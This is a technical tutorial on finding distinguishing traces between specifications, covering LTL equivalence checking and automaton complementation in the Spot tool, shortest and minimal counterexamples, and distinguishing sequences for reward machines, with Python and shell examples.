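Swapping fails for nondeterministic automata. For example, the complement of the automaton for the negated old rule should accept the old rule's language. After the swap, watching is accepting, and the automaton can stay in watching on any letter, so it accepts every trace, including those with unanswered alarms. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one run succeeds, so its complement must track all possible runs at once and accept only if every run fails.

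For Büchi automata, the complement also has to keep track of which runs return to accepting states, which makes it very large in the worst case. Max Michel showed in 1988 that for some automata with about n states, every complement has at least n! states, which is over 3.6 million when n = 10.

The need to complement an automaton also limits how a tool can search. In the Spot mailing list thread *Kripke, twa_product and twa_graph*, Pierre asked why Spot's comparison functions accept different kinds of automata. Duret-Lutz replied that searching for a distinguishing word requires complementing one of the two automata, or maybe both, and that Spot cannot do this "on the fly", building states only when the search reaches them. It first has to store at least one of the automata in full.

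Other algorithms can test whether one language contains another without this step. Spot 2.12 added one for Büchi automata, called FORQ, in 2024, but kept complementation as the default. In the notes for Spot 2.13.2, Duret-Lutz (2025) reports a fix to the FORQ function that finds a distinguishing word, which could return different words on different computer architectures. Each word could still be a valid proof of a difference, so the choice of trace can be arbitrary. However, a team that stores traces with its specifications would see the traces change even when the specifications had not.

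### How hard LTL equivalence is

Two formulas φ and ψ differ exactly when some trace satisfies

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

This formula is about twice as long as φ and ψ together, so deciding equivalence is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than deciding whether a formula has a satisfying trace. The previous section showed the converse, so LTL equivalence is also PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes.

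Polynomial memory is enough even though the automata can have exponentially many states, because a program can describe a single state briefly, roughly as a list of the subformulas that must be true from now on. It can then search the automaton while holding only a few states in memory, though it has to work out the same states repeatedly. Practical tools usually store the states they have built, so memory may limit them before running time does.

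PSPACE-completeness means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every pair of formulas, and probably none exists, but a typical comparison can still be fast. The robot formulas gave automata with two or three states, which a program can compare almost instantly. The main risk of slowness is in translating long formulas with many nested temporal operators or many propositions into automata.

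Preprocessing can greatly reduce running time. Spot 2.12 extended a step that replaces Boolean combinations of propositions with single new propositions before translation. Duret-Lutz reports that the running time on his laptop fell from 36 seconds to 0.1 seconds on one benchmark for synthesis, where the tool builds a controller instead of comparing formulas.

### The comparison in Spot

Spot offers the comparison in Python, C++ and on the command line, and its web application has a tab that compares two formulas and returns distinguishing words. This Python fragment compares the old robot rule with rewrite A:

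```python
import spot

old = spot.formula('G(alarm -> (stop U reset))')
new = spot.formula('G(alarm -> (stop W reset))')
aut_old, aut_new = old.translate(), new.translate()

word = aut_old.exclusive_word(aut_new)
if word is None:
    print('equivalent')
else:
    print(word)
    print('old accepts:', aut_old.intersects(word.as_automaton()))
```

The function exclusive_word returns a lasso that exactly one of the two automata accepts. Spot's *Containment checks* demonstrates it on GFa ("a is true infinitely often") and FGa ("from some point on, a is always true"), for which it returns cycle{a; !a}, where ! means "not".

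The resulting word doesn't indicate whether the old or the new rule accepts it. The last line of the fragment checks this by turning the word into an automaton and testing whether that automaton has a trace in common with the old rule. Duret-Lutz suggested this method in reply to a user's question (Faruq, *Evaluating a word on an automaton/formula*). The line prints "old accepts: False" because the old rule accepts none of this pair's distinguishing traces.

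To ask for a particular direction, a user can code the procedure above directly:

```python
neg_old = spot.formula.Not(old).translate()
neg_new = spot.formula.Not(new).translate()

print(spot.product(aut_new, neg_old).accepting_word())  # new-only
print(spot.product(aut_old, neg_new).accepting_word())  # old-only
```

The first call returns a lasso and the second returns None. Reviewers usually need both calls, because exclusive_word stops at one trace.

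If a yes-or-no answer is enough, spot.are_equivalent provides it. For formulas, Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* explains that the check builds an automaton for each formula and each negation, then tests two products for emptiness. A related object stores the automata between calls, which saves time when comparing one old rule with many proposed rewrites.

On the command line, ltlfilt reads formulas and prints only those that pass a test:

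```sh
ltlfilt -f 'G(alarm -> (stop U reset))' \
        --equivalent-to 'G(alarm -> (stop W reset))'
```

This prints nothing, because the formulas are not equivalent. With `-c`, it prints the number of matches, here 0. With `-q`, it only sets its exit status, which is convenient in a script that runs after every edit. To compare formulas in two files, Duret-Lutz suggests reading one with `-F` and inserting the other with the shell's `cat` command. None of these commands produces a trace, so they suit an automatic check that alerts a person only when something has changed.

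The release notes from Spot (2026) for version 2.16, dated 3 September, describe a new method for comparing two deterministic automata. With this method, are_equivalent builds a single exclusive-or product and tests whether it is empty, instead of testing for inclusion in each direction. The notes describe this as simpler and slightly faster.

An exclusive-or product accepts a trace if exactly one of the two automata accepts it, so its language is the whole difference set. This is the infinite-trace version of marking the pairs whose verdicts differ. The construction works because a deterministic automaton has at most one run on each trace, and that run determines the verdict. If the automata are nondeterministic, a trace that both accept may also have failing runs, and the product could wrongly accept the trace because of one of them.

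The automata for the old rule and rewrite A are deterministic and have the same arrows, so their runs are always in states of the same name. The verdicts differ only when both runs stay in the waiting state forever, which rewrite A accepts and the old rule does not. The single product therefore gives the complete difference between the two versions, and this matches the argument by hand.

### Finite traces in Spot

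For LTLf, Spot has two routes. Version 2.14, released in June 2025, introduced a tool called ltlf2dfa, which translates a formula into a deterministic finite automaton and stores the arrows as decision diagrams. A decision diagram asks about one proposition at a time until it knows the next state. For the state clear in the old robot rule, the questions could be:

- Is there an alarm? If not, stay in clear.
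- If so, is there a reset? If there is, stay in clear.
- If not, is the robot stopped? If it is, go to waiting, and otherwise reject.

Three questions cover all eight letters, and the saving can be much larger with more propositions. The diagrams can also share parts. Spot's `product_xor` combines two such automata into one that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the two formulas disagree. A breadth-first search for an accepting state then finds a shortest such trace.

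The older route turns the finite-trace problem into an infinite-trace problem. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed adding a proposition, "alive", which is true at every step of the finite trace and false forever afterwards. The one-step trace {alarm, reset} then becomes

alarm ∧ reset ∧ alive ; cycle{ ¬alive }

The formula has to change too, so that it ignores everything after the end. Duret-Lutz (2026), in *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL*, lists the original rules, which include the following, where φ′ and ψ′ are the translations of φ and ψ:

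| LTLf | LTL with "alive" |
|---|---|
| X[!] φ (strong next) | X(alive ∧ φ′) |
| X φ (weak next) | X(¬alive ∨ φ′) |
| F φ | F(alive ∧ φ′) |
| G φ | G(¬alive ∨ φ′) |
| φ U ψ | φ′ U (alive ∧ ψ′) |

A further condition, alive ∧ (alive U G¬alive), makes sure that the trace has at least one step and eventually ends. The strictly-later rule then becomes

G(¬alive ∨ (alarm → X(alive ∧ F(alive ∧ reset))))

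together with that condition. On the encoded one-step trace, there is an alarm at step 0 but "alive" is false at step 1, so the formula is false, as it should be. After translating both rules, a program can compare them with the ordinary LTL procedure. Cutting the resulting lasso where "alive" becomes false gives the finite trace.

Spot can translate LTLf into LTL, then into a deterministic Büchi automaton, and finally into a finite automaton. Duret-Lutz calls this approach "very slow" in the notes for version 2.14 and recommends ltlf2dfa instead.

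Duret-Lutz's 2026 note also improves the encoding. Spot can translate LTL formulas of a certain form, called syntactic obligations, directly into minimal deterministic Büchi automata. The original rules often produce formulas outside this form, even though an equivalent formula inside it always exists. For example, GFa on a finite trace means that a is true at the last step. The original rules turn it into G(¬alive ∨ F(alive ∧ a)), which nests an F inside a G. The new rules give G(¬alive ∨ (a R alive)), which has no F and expresses the same requirement as "the trace does not end before a is true". Spot 2.16 uses the new rules by default. Deterministic automata are also easier to complement, so the change should help with comparisons too, although the note reports no timings for them.

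With either route, Spot reads a plain X as the weak next. If someone writes the strictly-later rule with X instead of X[!], an alarm at the last step no longer needs a reset. The trace {alarm, reset} then satisfies both rules, so it no longer distinguishes them. Leaving out the "[!]" also turns a strengthening into an incomparable change, because the one-step trace {alarm} satisfies only the version with the weak X, and the two-step trace {alarm, reset} ; ∅ satisfies only the same-or-later rule.

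## Making the trace shorter and less detailed

A distinguishing trace proves a difference whatever its size, but a person has to read it. Schuppan and Biere (2005) remark in *Shortest Counterexamples for Symbolic Model Checking of LTL with Past* that shorter counterexamples are typically easier to understand. Ehlers writes in *Short Witnesses and Accepting Lassos in ω-automata* that most researchers in the area use length as the measure of quality.

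A trace's length is only its number of steps, though. A two-step trace over 20 propositions contains 40 truth values, most of which may be irrelevant to the disagreement. Simplifying a trace therefore means reducing both the number of steps and the number of stated values. Rewrite B's old-only trace, {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, has two steps and six values.

### The shortest run and the shortest trace

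There are many ways to write one trace as a lasso, but Jankola and Strejček, in *Tighter Construction of Tight Büchi Automata*, prove that only one of them is shortest. It is easy to find. First, replace the cycle by the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Then, as long as the stem and the cycle end in the same letter, delete that letter from the stem and move it from the end of the cycle to the front. If p, q and r are three different letters,

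p ; q ; cycle{ r ; q ; r ; q }

first becomes p ; q ; cycle{ r ; q } and then p ; cycle{ q ; r }, so the trace has length 3.

Choosing which trace to write down is much harder. When two specifications differ, many traces usually satisfy one but not the other, and a program has to find one of these whose shortest form is as short as possible. The usual algorithms look for short runs of an automaton, but a run may need more steps than the trace it reads.

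Spot's documentation contains an example of this. Version 2.16 introduced a command-line tool that lists the lassos an automaton accepts. The page for Spot's *autwords* applies it to GFa ∧ FGb, "a is true infinitely often, and from some point on b is always true", and gives this as the first result:

a & b; cycle{a & b}

The first result has length 2, but a and b are both true at every step, so cycle{a & b} is the same trace with length 1. The next two results have the same stem and a two-step cycle, with b true at both steps and a true at only one.

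The extra step comes from the automaton. A two-state automaton that fits this output starts in the state "undecided", where it can stay on any letter. It can move to "committed" on a letter where a and b are both true, and from then on it can only read letters where b is true. Each step within committed is accepting if a is also true. A step that stays in undecided can't be accepting, because the automaton would then accept traces in which b is false infinitely often. Every accepting cycle is therefore in committed, and a run needs one step to get there, even if that step reads the same letter as the cycle.

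The gap can be much larger. Jankola and Strejček give an automaton that accepts b ; cycle{ a ; b ; c }, a trace of length 4, but its shortest accepting run on that trace has a stem of 5 steps and a cycle of 9. The run is in a new state each time the trace starts its cycle again, so it has to read the cycle several times before it can repeat.

A reviewer wants a short trace rather than a short run of the automaton. The length of a run can depend on how the formula was translated into an automaton, so a short run is useful mainly to someone studying the automaton.

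### How hard each one is to find

Known algorithms find a shortest accepting run of a Büchi automaton in time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows. Such a run visits no state twice before it starts to repeat, so its stem and cycle together have at most as many steps as the automaton has states. *Lower Bounds on Witnesses for Nonemptiness of Universal Co-Büchi Automata* mentions this bound in a footnote.

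A generalized Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting states, and a run must visit each set infinitely often. Finding a shortest accepting run in such an automaton is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every case probably doesn't exist. Ehlers proves that even getting within a constant factor of the shortest length is NP-hard. An argument similar to the proof starts from the problem of choosing the smallest committee with at least one member from each of several groups. Each person becomes a state, arrows connect all the states, and each group becomes an accepting set. An accepting cycle must then pass through a member of every group, so a shortest cycle gives a smallest committee.

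This matters for comparing specifications because the product of two Büchi automata is a generalized Büchi automaton, with an accepting set from each. The difficulty comes from having many sets. With only two, a program can still try every pair of accepting states and every state where the stem could join the cycle, and add up the lengths of the shortest paths between them.

The shortest-trace problem is NP-complete even in an ordinary Büchi automaton, a result Ehlers credits to a 2006 paper by Orna Kupferman and Sarai Sheinvald-Faragy. Ehlers extends the result to the other common kinds of automata, including safety automata, in which every infinite run is accepting. The other names in this table refer to other rules about which states a run may or must visit infinitely often.

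| Acceptance condition | Shortest accepting run | Shortest accepted trace |
|---|---|---|
| safety, Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Rabin | polynomial time | NP-complete; NP-hard to approximate within any polynomial |
| generalized Büchi, Streett | NP-complete; NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor | as above |
| Muller | NP-complete; NP-hard to approximate within a factor below 321/320 | as above |

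Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a trace whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the shortest length, such as its square or cube.

Ehlers proves this with a safety automaton built from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of m yes/no variables satisfies every clause in a list. The automaton reads blocks of m values, each followed by a separator. It checks a long series of blocks against the first clause only, then an equally long series against the second, and so on. After the last clause, it accepts anything.

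If one assignment satisfies every clause, repeating its block forever gives an accepted trace of length m + 1. Otherwise, no block can pass every check, so the blocks have to change along the way. A lasso can only do this if its stem and cycle together are longer than one series, because otherwise some block in its cycle would meet every clause. The series can be as long as any chosen polynomial, so an algorithm that came reasonably close to the shortest trace would decide whether a satisfying assignment exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The length of the run doesn't reveal the answer, since every accepting run has to go through the whole series before it can repeat.

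These results describe the worst case. The shortest trace may still be easy to find when the two rules are short, and for the robot we can find it by hand.

### Tight automata

Schuppan and Biere call a Büchi automaton tight if, for every lasso-shaped trace it accepts, it has an accepting run with the same length as the trace's shortest form. On a tight automaton, the easy search for a shortest accepting run therefore also solves the hard problem of finding a shortest accepted trace.

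The automaton for GFa ∧ FGb becomes tight after two changes. The first lets runs start in committed as well as in undecided, so the trace cycle{a & b} has a run of length 1 that starts in committed and stays there. The second lets runs move from undecided to committed on any letter. This shortens the run for traces such as ∅ ; cycle{a & b}, where the original automaton needs three steps instead of two because it must read a step of the cycle before entering committed.

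The extra initial state is sometimes unavoidable. Jankola and Strejček prove this with an automaton that accepts cycle{a} and cycle{b} but not a ; cycle{b}. A tight version with only one initial state would need an accepting loop on that state for each letter, so it would also accept every mixture of the two.

To compare specifications, we need the product automaton to be tight, which it is if both of its component automata are tight. A trace has only one shortest form as a stem followed by a repeating cycle. If both automata accept the trace, each has a run with that same stem and cycle, so the two runs begin to repeat at the same point.

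Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi's 1994 translation from LTL, now known as CGH, produces a tight automaton. Each state of the automaton records which subformulas are true of the rest of the trace. When the trace begins to repeat, these truth values repeat too, so the run does as well. The truth table for the old robot rule could stop after four rows for the same reason. But CGH produces generalized Büchi automata, so finding a shortest run may be hard again if there are many accepting sets.

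The other way is to add states to an existing Büchi automaton, as Jankola and Strejček do. Suppose reading a takes an automaton from state p to state q, and from q back to p. The trace cycle{a} has length 1, but a run needs two steps to return to p. Their construction adds a state that follows both halves of this run at once, with one copy of the automaton in p and the other in q. After a single a, each copy is where the other began, so the two halves form a complete cycle and the new automaton can repeat after one letter.

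Following many partial runs at once takes many states. For an automaton with n states, the number grows at most in proportion to n! · n³, which is lower than the bounds for the earlier constructions. A large increase is sometimes unavoidable, since Jankola and Strejček's lower bound implies that for some ten-state automata with accepting arrows, every tight equivalent needs almost a million states.

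Typical formulas are much less demanding. Jankola and Strejček implemented the construction in a tool called Tightener and compared it with CGH on 219 formulas from the literature. The tight automata from Tightener had 37 states on average, and those from CGH about 162. Tightener's automaton was smaller in about 82% of cases. But Tightener reached the 15-minute time limit on 28 formulas, which the average leaves out, while CGH always finished. Jankola and Strejček note that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two tools produce different kinds of automata.

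### What Spot guarantees

Three parts of Spot look as though they might return a shortest trace, and the documentation doesn't guarantee it for any of them.

Given a run, the function `reduce` looks for an accepting part of the cycle, tries to close a cycle around that part in fewer steps, and then tries to find a shorter stem. In Spot's description, the resulting run is still accepting and "no longer than this one". It may be as long as the original, even if a shorter run exists elsewhere in the automaton.

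The function `simplify` works on words, which can stand for many traces because their steps are Boolean conditions. The documentation from Spot lists three reductions:

- If a single letter can satisfy all the conditions in the cycle, combine them into a cycle of length 1. For example, cycle{a; b} becomes cycle{a & b}.
- If the end of the stem fits into the cycle, remove it from the stem and rotate the cycle. This turns a & b; cycle{a & b} into cycle{a & b}.
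- If a condition contains an "or", keep only one of the alternatives.

The first reduction can produce a trace shorter than the run it came from, and the second fixes the example from the autwords page. But all three reductions are limited to the traces that the original word represents, and none of them shortens cycle{a; !a; a; !a}, even though the second half of that cycle repeats the first.

Neither the autwords web page nor the tool's manual, Spot's *AUTWORDS* (2026), specifies the order in which autwords lists its results. However, the Spot release notes introduce autwords together with a C++ class called `lasso_enumerator`, under the same issue number, so the tool very probably uses that class. According to its documentation, the class orders results by increasing total length, with the shorter stem first in a tie.

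This order is based on runs, so the first result has a shortest accepting run. However, its trace may have a shorter form, as GFa ∧ FGb shows, and some other trace may be shorter still. On a tight automaton, the first result would be a shortest trace, provided the tool keeps all the initial states instead of merging them into one.

The list can also contain the same trace more than once. A second example on the autwords page counts 40 results for GFa ∧ GFb with a stem of length 1 and a cycle of length 1 or 2, which matches a count by hand. The stem can be any of the four letters. A cycle of length 1 has to be a & b, and a cycle of length 2 needs a in at least one step and b in at least one step, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities. The total is therefore 4 × (1 + 9) = 40. But cycle{a & b} and cycle{a & b; a & b} both repeat a & b forever, so there are only 36 different traces.

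### A search that guarantees a shortest trace

A program can guarantee a shortest trace by trying the lengths in order:

1. Run the usual equivalence check. If the versions differ, put the lasso it returns into its shortest form and call its length L.
2. For each n from 1 to L − 1, go through every lasso of total length n. This means every stem length from 0 to n − 1 and every choice of n letters.
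3. Evaluate both formulas on each lasso, and stop at the first one where the verdicts differ. That lasso is a shortest distinguishing trace.
4. If the search finds none, the lasso from step 1 was already a shortest one.

To find a shortest trace in a particular direction, the program runs the check in that direction and counts only lassos with the right pair of verdicts.

The program can also skip the equivalence check and test lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on directly, but then it needs a maximum length to test. Kupferman and Piterman's bound lets it stop at N, the number of states in a Büchi automaton for the difference set. If no lasso of length N or less distinguishes the versions, they are equivalent.

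With three propositions, there are n · 8ⁿ ways to write a lasso of length n. That is 8 for length 1, 128 for length 2 and 1,536 for length 3, few enough for a computer to evaluate immediately. With 20 propositions, there are about a million lassos of length 1 alone.

For larger problems, a program can use bounded model checking, which searches each length with a SAT solver. The solver looks for values of Boolean variables that make a formula true. Here the variables stand for the unknown letters and the position where the cycle begins, and the formula requires one version to accept the lasso and the other to reject it. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006) describe efficient encodings for this method and an alternative that also finds shortest counterexamples, by turning the problem into a reachability search on decision diagrams.

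Ehlers cuts the same exhaustive search off early, which makes it fast but weakens the guarantee. The algorithm tries only lassos up to a length that grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and if none works, it returns an ordinary accepting lasso. It runs in polynomial time for a fixed set of letters. If the shortest trace has length n, the result is at most cⁿ long, for any c > 1 chosen in advance. This bound is loose, but the earlier result rules out a polynomial one.

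For rewrite B, we can do the whole search by hand. A lasso of length 1 repeats a single letter forever, so the rest of the trace is the same from every position, and X φ is true at a position exactly when φ is. The old rule, G(alarm → (stop U reset)), and rewrite B, G(alarm → X(stop U reset)), differ only in the X. They therefore agree on all eight lassos of length 1, and a distinguishing trace needs at least two steps.

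The two traces from the comparison by hand, {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } and {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} }, both have length 2, so each is a shortest one in its direction. They are not the only ones. Working through the possible values for length 2 gives these patterns:

| Pattern | Who accepts it | Number of traces |
|---|---|---|
| {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, with stop true or false at either step | old rule | 4 |
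| cycle{ {alarm, reset} ; ∅ }, starting at either letter, with stop true or false at the alarm | old rule | 4 |
| {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} }, with alarm and stop true or false in the cycle | rewrite B | 4 |
| cycle{ {alarm} ; {reset} }, starting at either letter, with stop true or false at the reset | rewrite B | 4 |

So 16 traces are tied for shortest, eight in each direction, and a tool that is guaranteed only to return a shortest trace could return any of them.

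### Leaving out values

Many of these 16 traces differ only in values that play no part in the disagreement. A free value is the value of a proposition at some step that we can flip without changing either verdict. Here is what happens when we flip each value in the old-only trace {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }:

| Value | After flipping it | Free? |
|---|---|---|
| step 0: alarm is true | no alarm ever sounds, so both versions accept | no |
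| step 0: reset is true | the alarm never gets a reset, so both reject | no |
| step 0: stop is false | the old rule accepts and rewrite B rejects, as before | yes |
| cycle: alarm is false | later alarms never get a reset, so both reject | no |
| cycle: reset is false | a reset comes after the alarm, so both accept | no |
| cycle: stop is false | the old rule accepts and rewrite B rejects, as before | yes |

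It makes no difference to either verdict whether the robot moves, so four of the six values remain. In Spot's notation the trace becomes

alarm & reset; cycle{!alarm & !reset}

This line represents infinitely many traces, because "stop" can take any value at any step, and its values can differ between repetitions of the cycle. A trace that fills in the missing values is called a completion. To get one, a user can call the Spot function `use_all_aps`, which sets the missing propositions to false by default.

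A line like this is only good evidence if every completion distinguishes the versions in the same direction. For an old-only trace, that means the old version rejects none of the completions and the new version accepts none of them. Spot can test both. Suppose `word` contains the line above, `neg_old` is the automaton for the negated old rule and `aut_new` is the one for rewrite B:

```python
print(word.intersects(neg_old))  # old version rejects some completion?
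print(word.intersects(aut_new))  # new version accepts some completion?
```

Both lines print False, so the four values are enough. If we also leave out "!reset" in the cycle, the second line prints True, because a reset may now come after the alarm, in which case rewrite B accepts.

The test is unnecessary for a word taken directly from a run of the product automaton, because every completion follows the same run and so the product accepts it. `simplify` is safe too, because it only narrows the set of traces. For example, the condition ¬p ∨ q covers three letters, and each of its two alternatives covers only two of them. People need the test when they remove values themselves or get a partly specified trace from another tool.

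### Minimal assignments

It isn't safe to flip values one at a time and then remove all the free ones together. Take the new-only trace for rewrite A, cycle{ {alarm, stop} }, and write it with two steps:

{alarm, stop} ; cycle{ {alarm, stop} }

The alarm at step 0 can be present or absent as long as the alarm in the cycle remains, and vice versa. If both are absent, both versions accept the trace.

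The solution is to remove one value at a time and test the remaining ones before removing another. The result is a minimal assignment, which means that we can't remove anything more. Its size can depend on the order. If we begin with the alarm in the cycle, nothing else can go, and five values remain:

alarm & stop & !reset; cycle{stop & !reset}

If we begin with the alarm at step 0, we can also remove "!reset" at that step, and only four values remain:

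stop; cycle{alarm & stop & !reset}

"Stop" must remain at step 0 because an alarm may now sound there, and rewrite A would reject a robot that moved then. Both results are minimal, but only the second is as small as possible for this two-step form. The one-step form, cycle{alarm & stop & !reset}, has three values, all necessary, so in this case it is better to shorten the trace before removing values.

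Ravi and Somenzi, in *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking*, developed a method of this kind for hardware, where a counterexample may involve thousands of signal changes. A SAT solver usually returns a value for every variable, relevant or not. They first tried removing as many values as possible while the rest still satisfied the solver's formula. In their experiments, this removed only 2% to 7% of the variables.

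They explain the poor result with a small circuit. It has an input a, a gate g₀ that outputs "not a", and a gate g₁ that outputs "a or g₀". The output of g₁ is always true, so you can explain it without knowing a. But the solver's formula also describes how each gate works, and an assignment must give values for both a and g₀ to satisfy that description. Most of the values were there to confirm that the gates worked properly, which the reader already assumes.

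Ravi and Somenzi therefore asked instead which inputs and initial values, together with the circuit, force the failure. Their program leaves out one value at a time, adds the condition that the failure does not happen, and calls the solver. If the solver finds no solution, the other values already force the failure, so the program removes that value for good. After checking the inputs, it keeps each internal signal that the user has marked as interesting and whose value follows from the remaining inputs.

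A puzzle about four children who have to cross a bridge at night illustrates the method. At most two can cross at once, they share one flashlight, and each walks at a different speed. The model checker checks the claim that no solution exists, so its counterexample is a solution. Two inputs select who crosses next. The full trace lists both inputs at all twelve steps, which makes 24 values. The reduced trace lists only nine, because the selection only matters when nobody is on the bridge. One of the nine is "A or B", since either choice leads to the same crossing.

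As in the robot example, the result depends on the order in which the program tries the values. Ravi and Somenzi note that a solver can also search for the smallest possible assignment, but that this takes a lot of computation.

The same procedure works for distinguishing traces if the condition "the failure happens" is replaced with "the old version accepts and the new one rejects", or the reverse. Each attempt to remove a value takes the two Spot tests above. A two-step trace over 20 propositions has 40 values, so the procedure runs at most 80 tests, all on automata that the program has already built.

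When propositions are the bits of a number, such as a speed or a temperature, removing them one by one may leave the number unreadable. *Making the Most of BMC Counterexamples* (Groce and Kroening, 2004) addresses the corresponding problem for programs by minimizing values according to the program's data types instead of the solver's Boolean variables.

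## Distinguishing sequences for reward machines

The specifications so far give a verdict on a whole trace. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, people usually specify a task with a reward instead, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximize. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads a letter at each step, outputs a reward and moves to its next state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, and may as well give the learning algorithm access to its structure. A reviewer can then inspect that structure too.

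The simple version of a reward machine, which is enough here, consists of:

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, possibly empty, which end the episode (one attempt at the task);
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next state for each state and letter;
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives a number for each state and letter.

Apart from the terminal states, this is a Mealy machine, an automaton with outputs on its arrows. In the general version, each state outputs a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. A distinguishing sequence for two general machines would have to include those details.

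Reward machines are easier to compare than LTL formulas. They are deterministic, so comparing them requires no complementation. They also output a reward at every step, so any difference between two machines appears after finitely many steps, and there is no need to search for a cycle. However, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. For example, no reward machine can capture the difference between the old robot rule and rewrite A, because only infinite traces reveal it.

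### Coffee, office, coffee, office

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of an office where a robot fetches and delivers coffee. Suppose the old machine gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery and nothing afterwards. The new machine also gives a reward of 1 for a delivery, but then returns to its initial state.

| State | Proposition that matters | Old machine | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
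| start | coffee | go to carrying, pay 0 | go to carrying, pay 0 |
| carrying | office | go to done, pay 1 | go to start, pay 1 |
| done | none | stay, pay 0 | no such state |

On any other letter, the machines stay where they are and pay 0.

The product works as it did for finite automata, except that the program compares the rewards on the arrows instead of the verdicts of the states. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) defines such a product for Mealy machines, with the pair of outputs as its output. From (start, start), the search visits four of the six possible pairs:

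| Pair (old, rewrite) | On coffee | On office |
|---|---|---|
| start, start | carrying, carrying; pay 0 and 0 | no move; pay 0 and 0 |
| carrying, carrying | no move; pay 0 and 0 | done, start; pay 1 and 1 |
| done, start | done, carrying; pay 0 and 0 | no move; pay 0 and 0 |
| done, carrying | no move; pay 0 and 0 | **pay 0 and 1** |

Only one path leads to the point where the rewards differ, so the shortest distinguishing sequence is coffee, office, coffee, office. The old machine outputs rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, and the rewritten machine outputs 0, 1, 0, 1.

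The search fits in a short Python function. Here `step` returns the next state and the reward:

```python
from collections import deque

def first_difference(old, new, letters, tol=0):
    start = (old.start, new.start)
    queue, seen = deque([(start, [])]), {start}
    while queue:
        (u, v), path = queue.popleft()
        for a in letters:
            u2, r = old.step(u, a)
            v2, s = new.step(v, a)
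            if abs(r - s) > tol:
                return path + [a], r, s
            if (u2, v2) not in seen:
                seen.add((u2, v2))
                queue.append(((u2, v2), path + [a]))
    return None
```

With the tolerance at 0, a result of None proves that the machines pay the same reward at every step of every sequence.

### The length bound

The shortest word that distinguishes two complete deterministic automata with m and n states has at most m + n − 2 letters. For two Mealy machines, the bound is m + n − 1. Panteleev (2014), in *Preset Distinguishing Sequences and Diameter of Transformation Semigroups*, credits Edward Moore with proving that a sequence of at most n − 1 letters can tell apart any two distinguishable states of an n-state Mealy machine, and that some machines need that many. The bound for two Mealy machines follows from treating them as one machine with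 m + n states.

The extra letter is there because a Mealy machine outputs nothing until it has read something. If we sort its states into groups as we did for finite automata, they therefore all begin in one group instead of two. In the coffee example, each additional letter splits off exactly one more group (a prime marks the rewrite's states):

| Longest sequence allowed | States that no such sequence separates |
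|---|---|
| 0 | {start, carrying, done, start′, carrying′} |
| 1 | {carrying, carrying′}, {start, done, start′} |
| 2 | {carrying, carrying′}, {start, start′}, {done} |
| 3 | {carrying}, {carrying′}, {start, start′}, {done} |
| 4 | every state is on its own |

The two initial states separate only at length 4, which is 3 + 2 − 1, so the example meets the bound.

This number is easy to get wrong. In lecture slides on comparing such machines, DeHon (2011) describes a brute-force method that tries every string whose length equals the number of states in the larger machine. Here that length would be three, and both machines give the same rewards on every sequence of three letters.

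Sometimes the new reward exists only as program code, and a tester can only feed it sequences and watch the output. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, explain that no finite test can then prove equivalence without further assumptions, because the code might behave differently after the test ends. If the hidden machine has at most as many states as the original and the tester can reliably reset it, a test of length proportional to pn³ is enough, where p is the number of letters and n the number of states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) studies a different assumption, that every hidden state is within k inputs of a state reached by a chosen set of sequences.

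### What the difference is worth

Agents usually maximize a discounted return, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from 0, the four-event sequence has a return of 0.9 under the old machine and 0.9 + 0.9³ = 1.629 under the rewrite, a difference of 0.729.

This assumes the four events happen at consecutive steps. If the robot needs five steps for each leg, the second delivery comes at step 19 and adds only about 0.135.

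The shortest sequence can also understate the change. A program can look for the largest difference by treating each letter as an action in the product and maximizing the difference in rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this technique, called value iteration, on single reward machines. For the coffee machines, the largest difference comes from repeating coffee and office forever, which gives the rewrite a return about 3.84 higher than the old machine's. The maximum in the other direction is 0 because the old machine never gives more reward than the rewrite.

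### Where the episode ends

In the example so far, the old machine kept running after the delivery and gave a reward of 0 at every later step. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the delivery leads to a terminal state and the episode ends. The old machine then has no third or fourth reward to compare, and the result depends on how the tool handles the missing rewards.

| Treatment of the ending | Shortest distinguishing sequence |
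|---|---|
| The old machine pays 0 after it ends | coffee, office, coffee, office |
| A missing reward counts as different from 0 | coffee, office, any letter |
| The end signal counts as part of the output | coffee, office |
| The environment ends every episode at the first delivery | none |

The difference is hidden in the last row because the rewrite never reaches the point where it would reward a second delivery. A limit of three steps per episode would also hide it.

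Conversely, suppose someone replaces the terminal state with an ordinary state that gives a reward of 0 forever. A tool that compares end signals will report the sequence coffee, office, even though the change doesn't affect the return, whatever the agent does. The end signal is still worth showing, but the reviewer should see it separately from the rewards.

### Three kinds of equality

Two reward machines can be equal in three senses, each of which implies the next. They may give the same reward at every step, which is what the product search checks. They may give the same return on every episode. Or they may have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

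If an episode can end after any step, two reward machines that give the same return for every episode also give the same reward at every step. The machines agree on the return of an episode that ends at a given step and on the return of the same episode without that step, so they must agree on the reward for that step.

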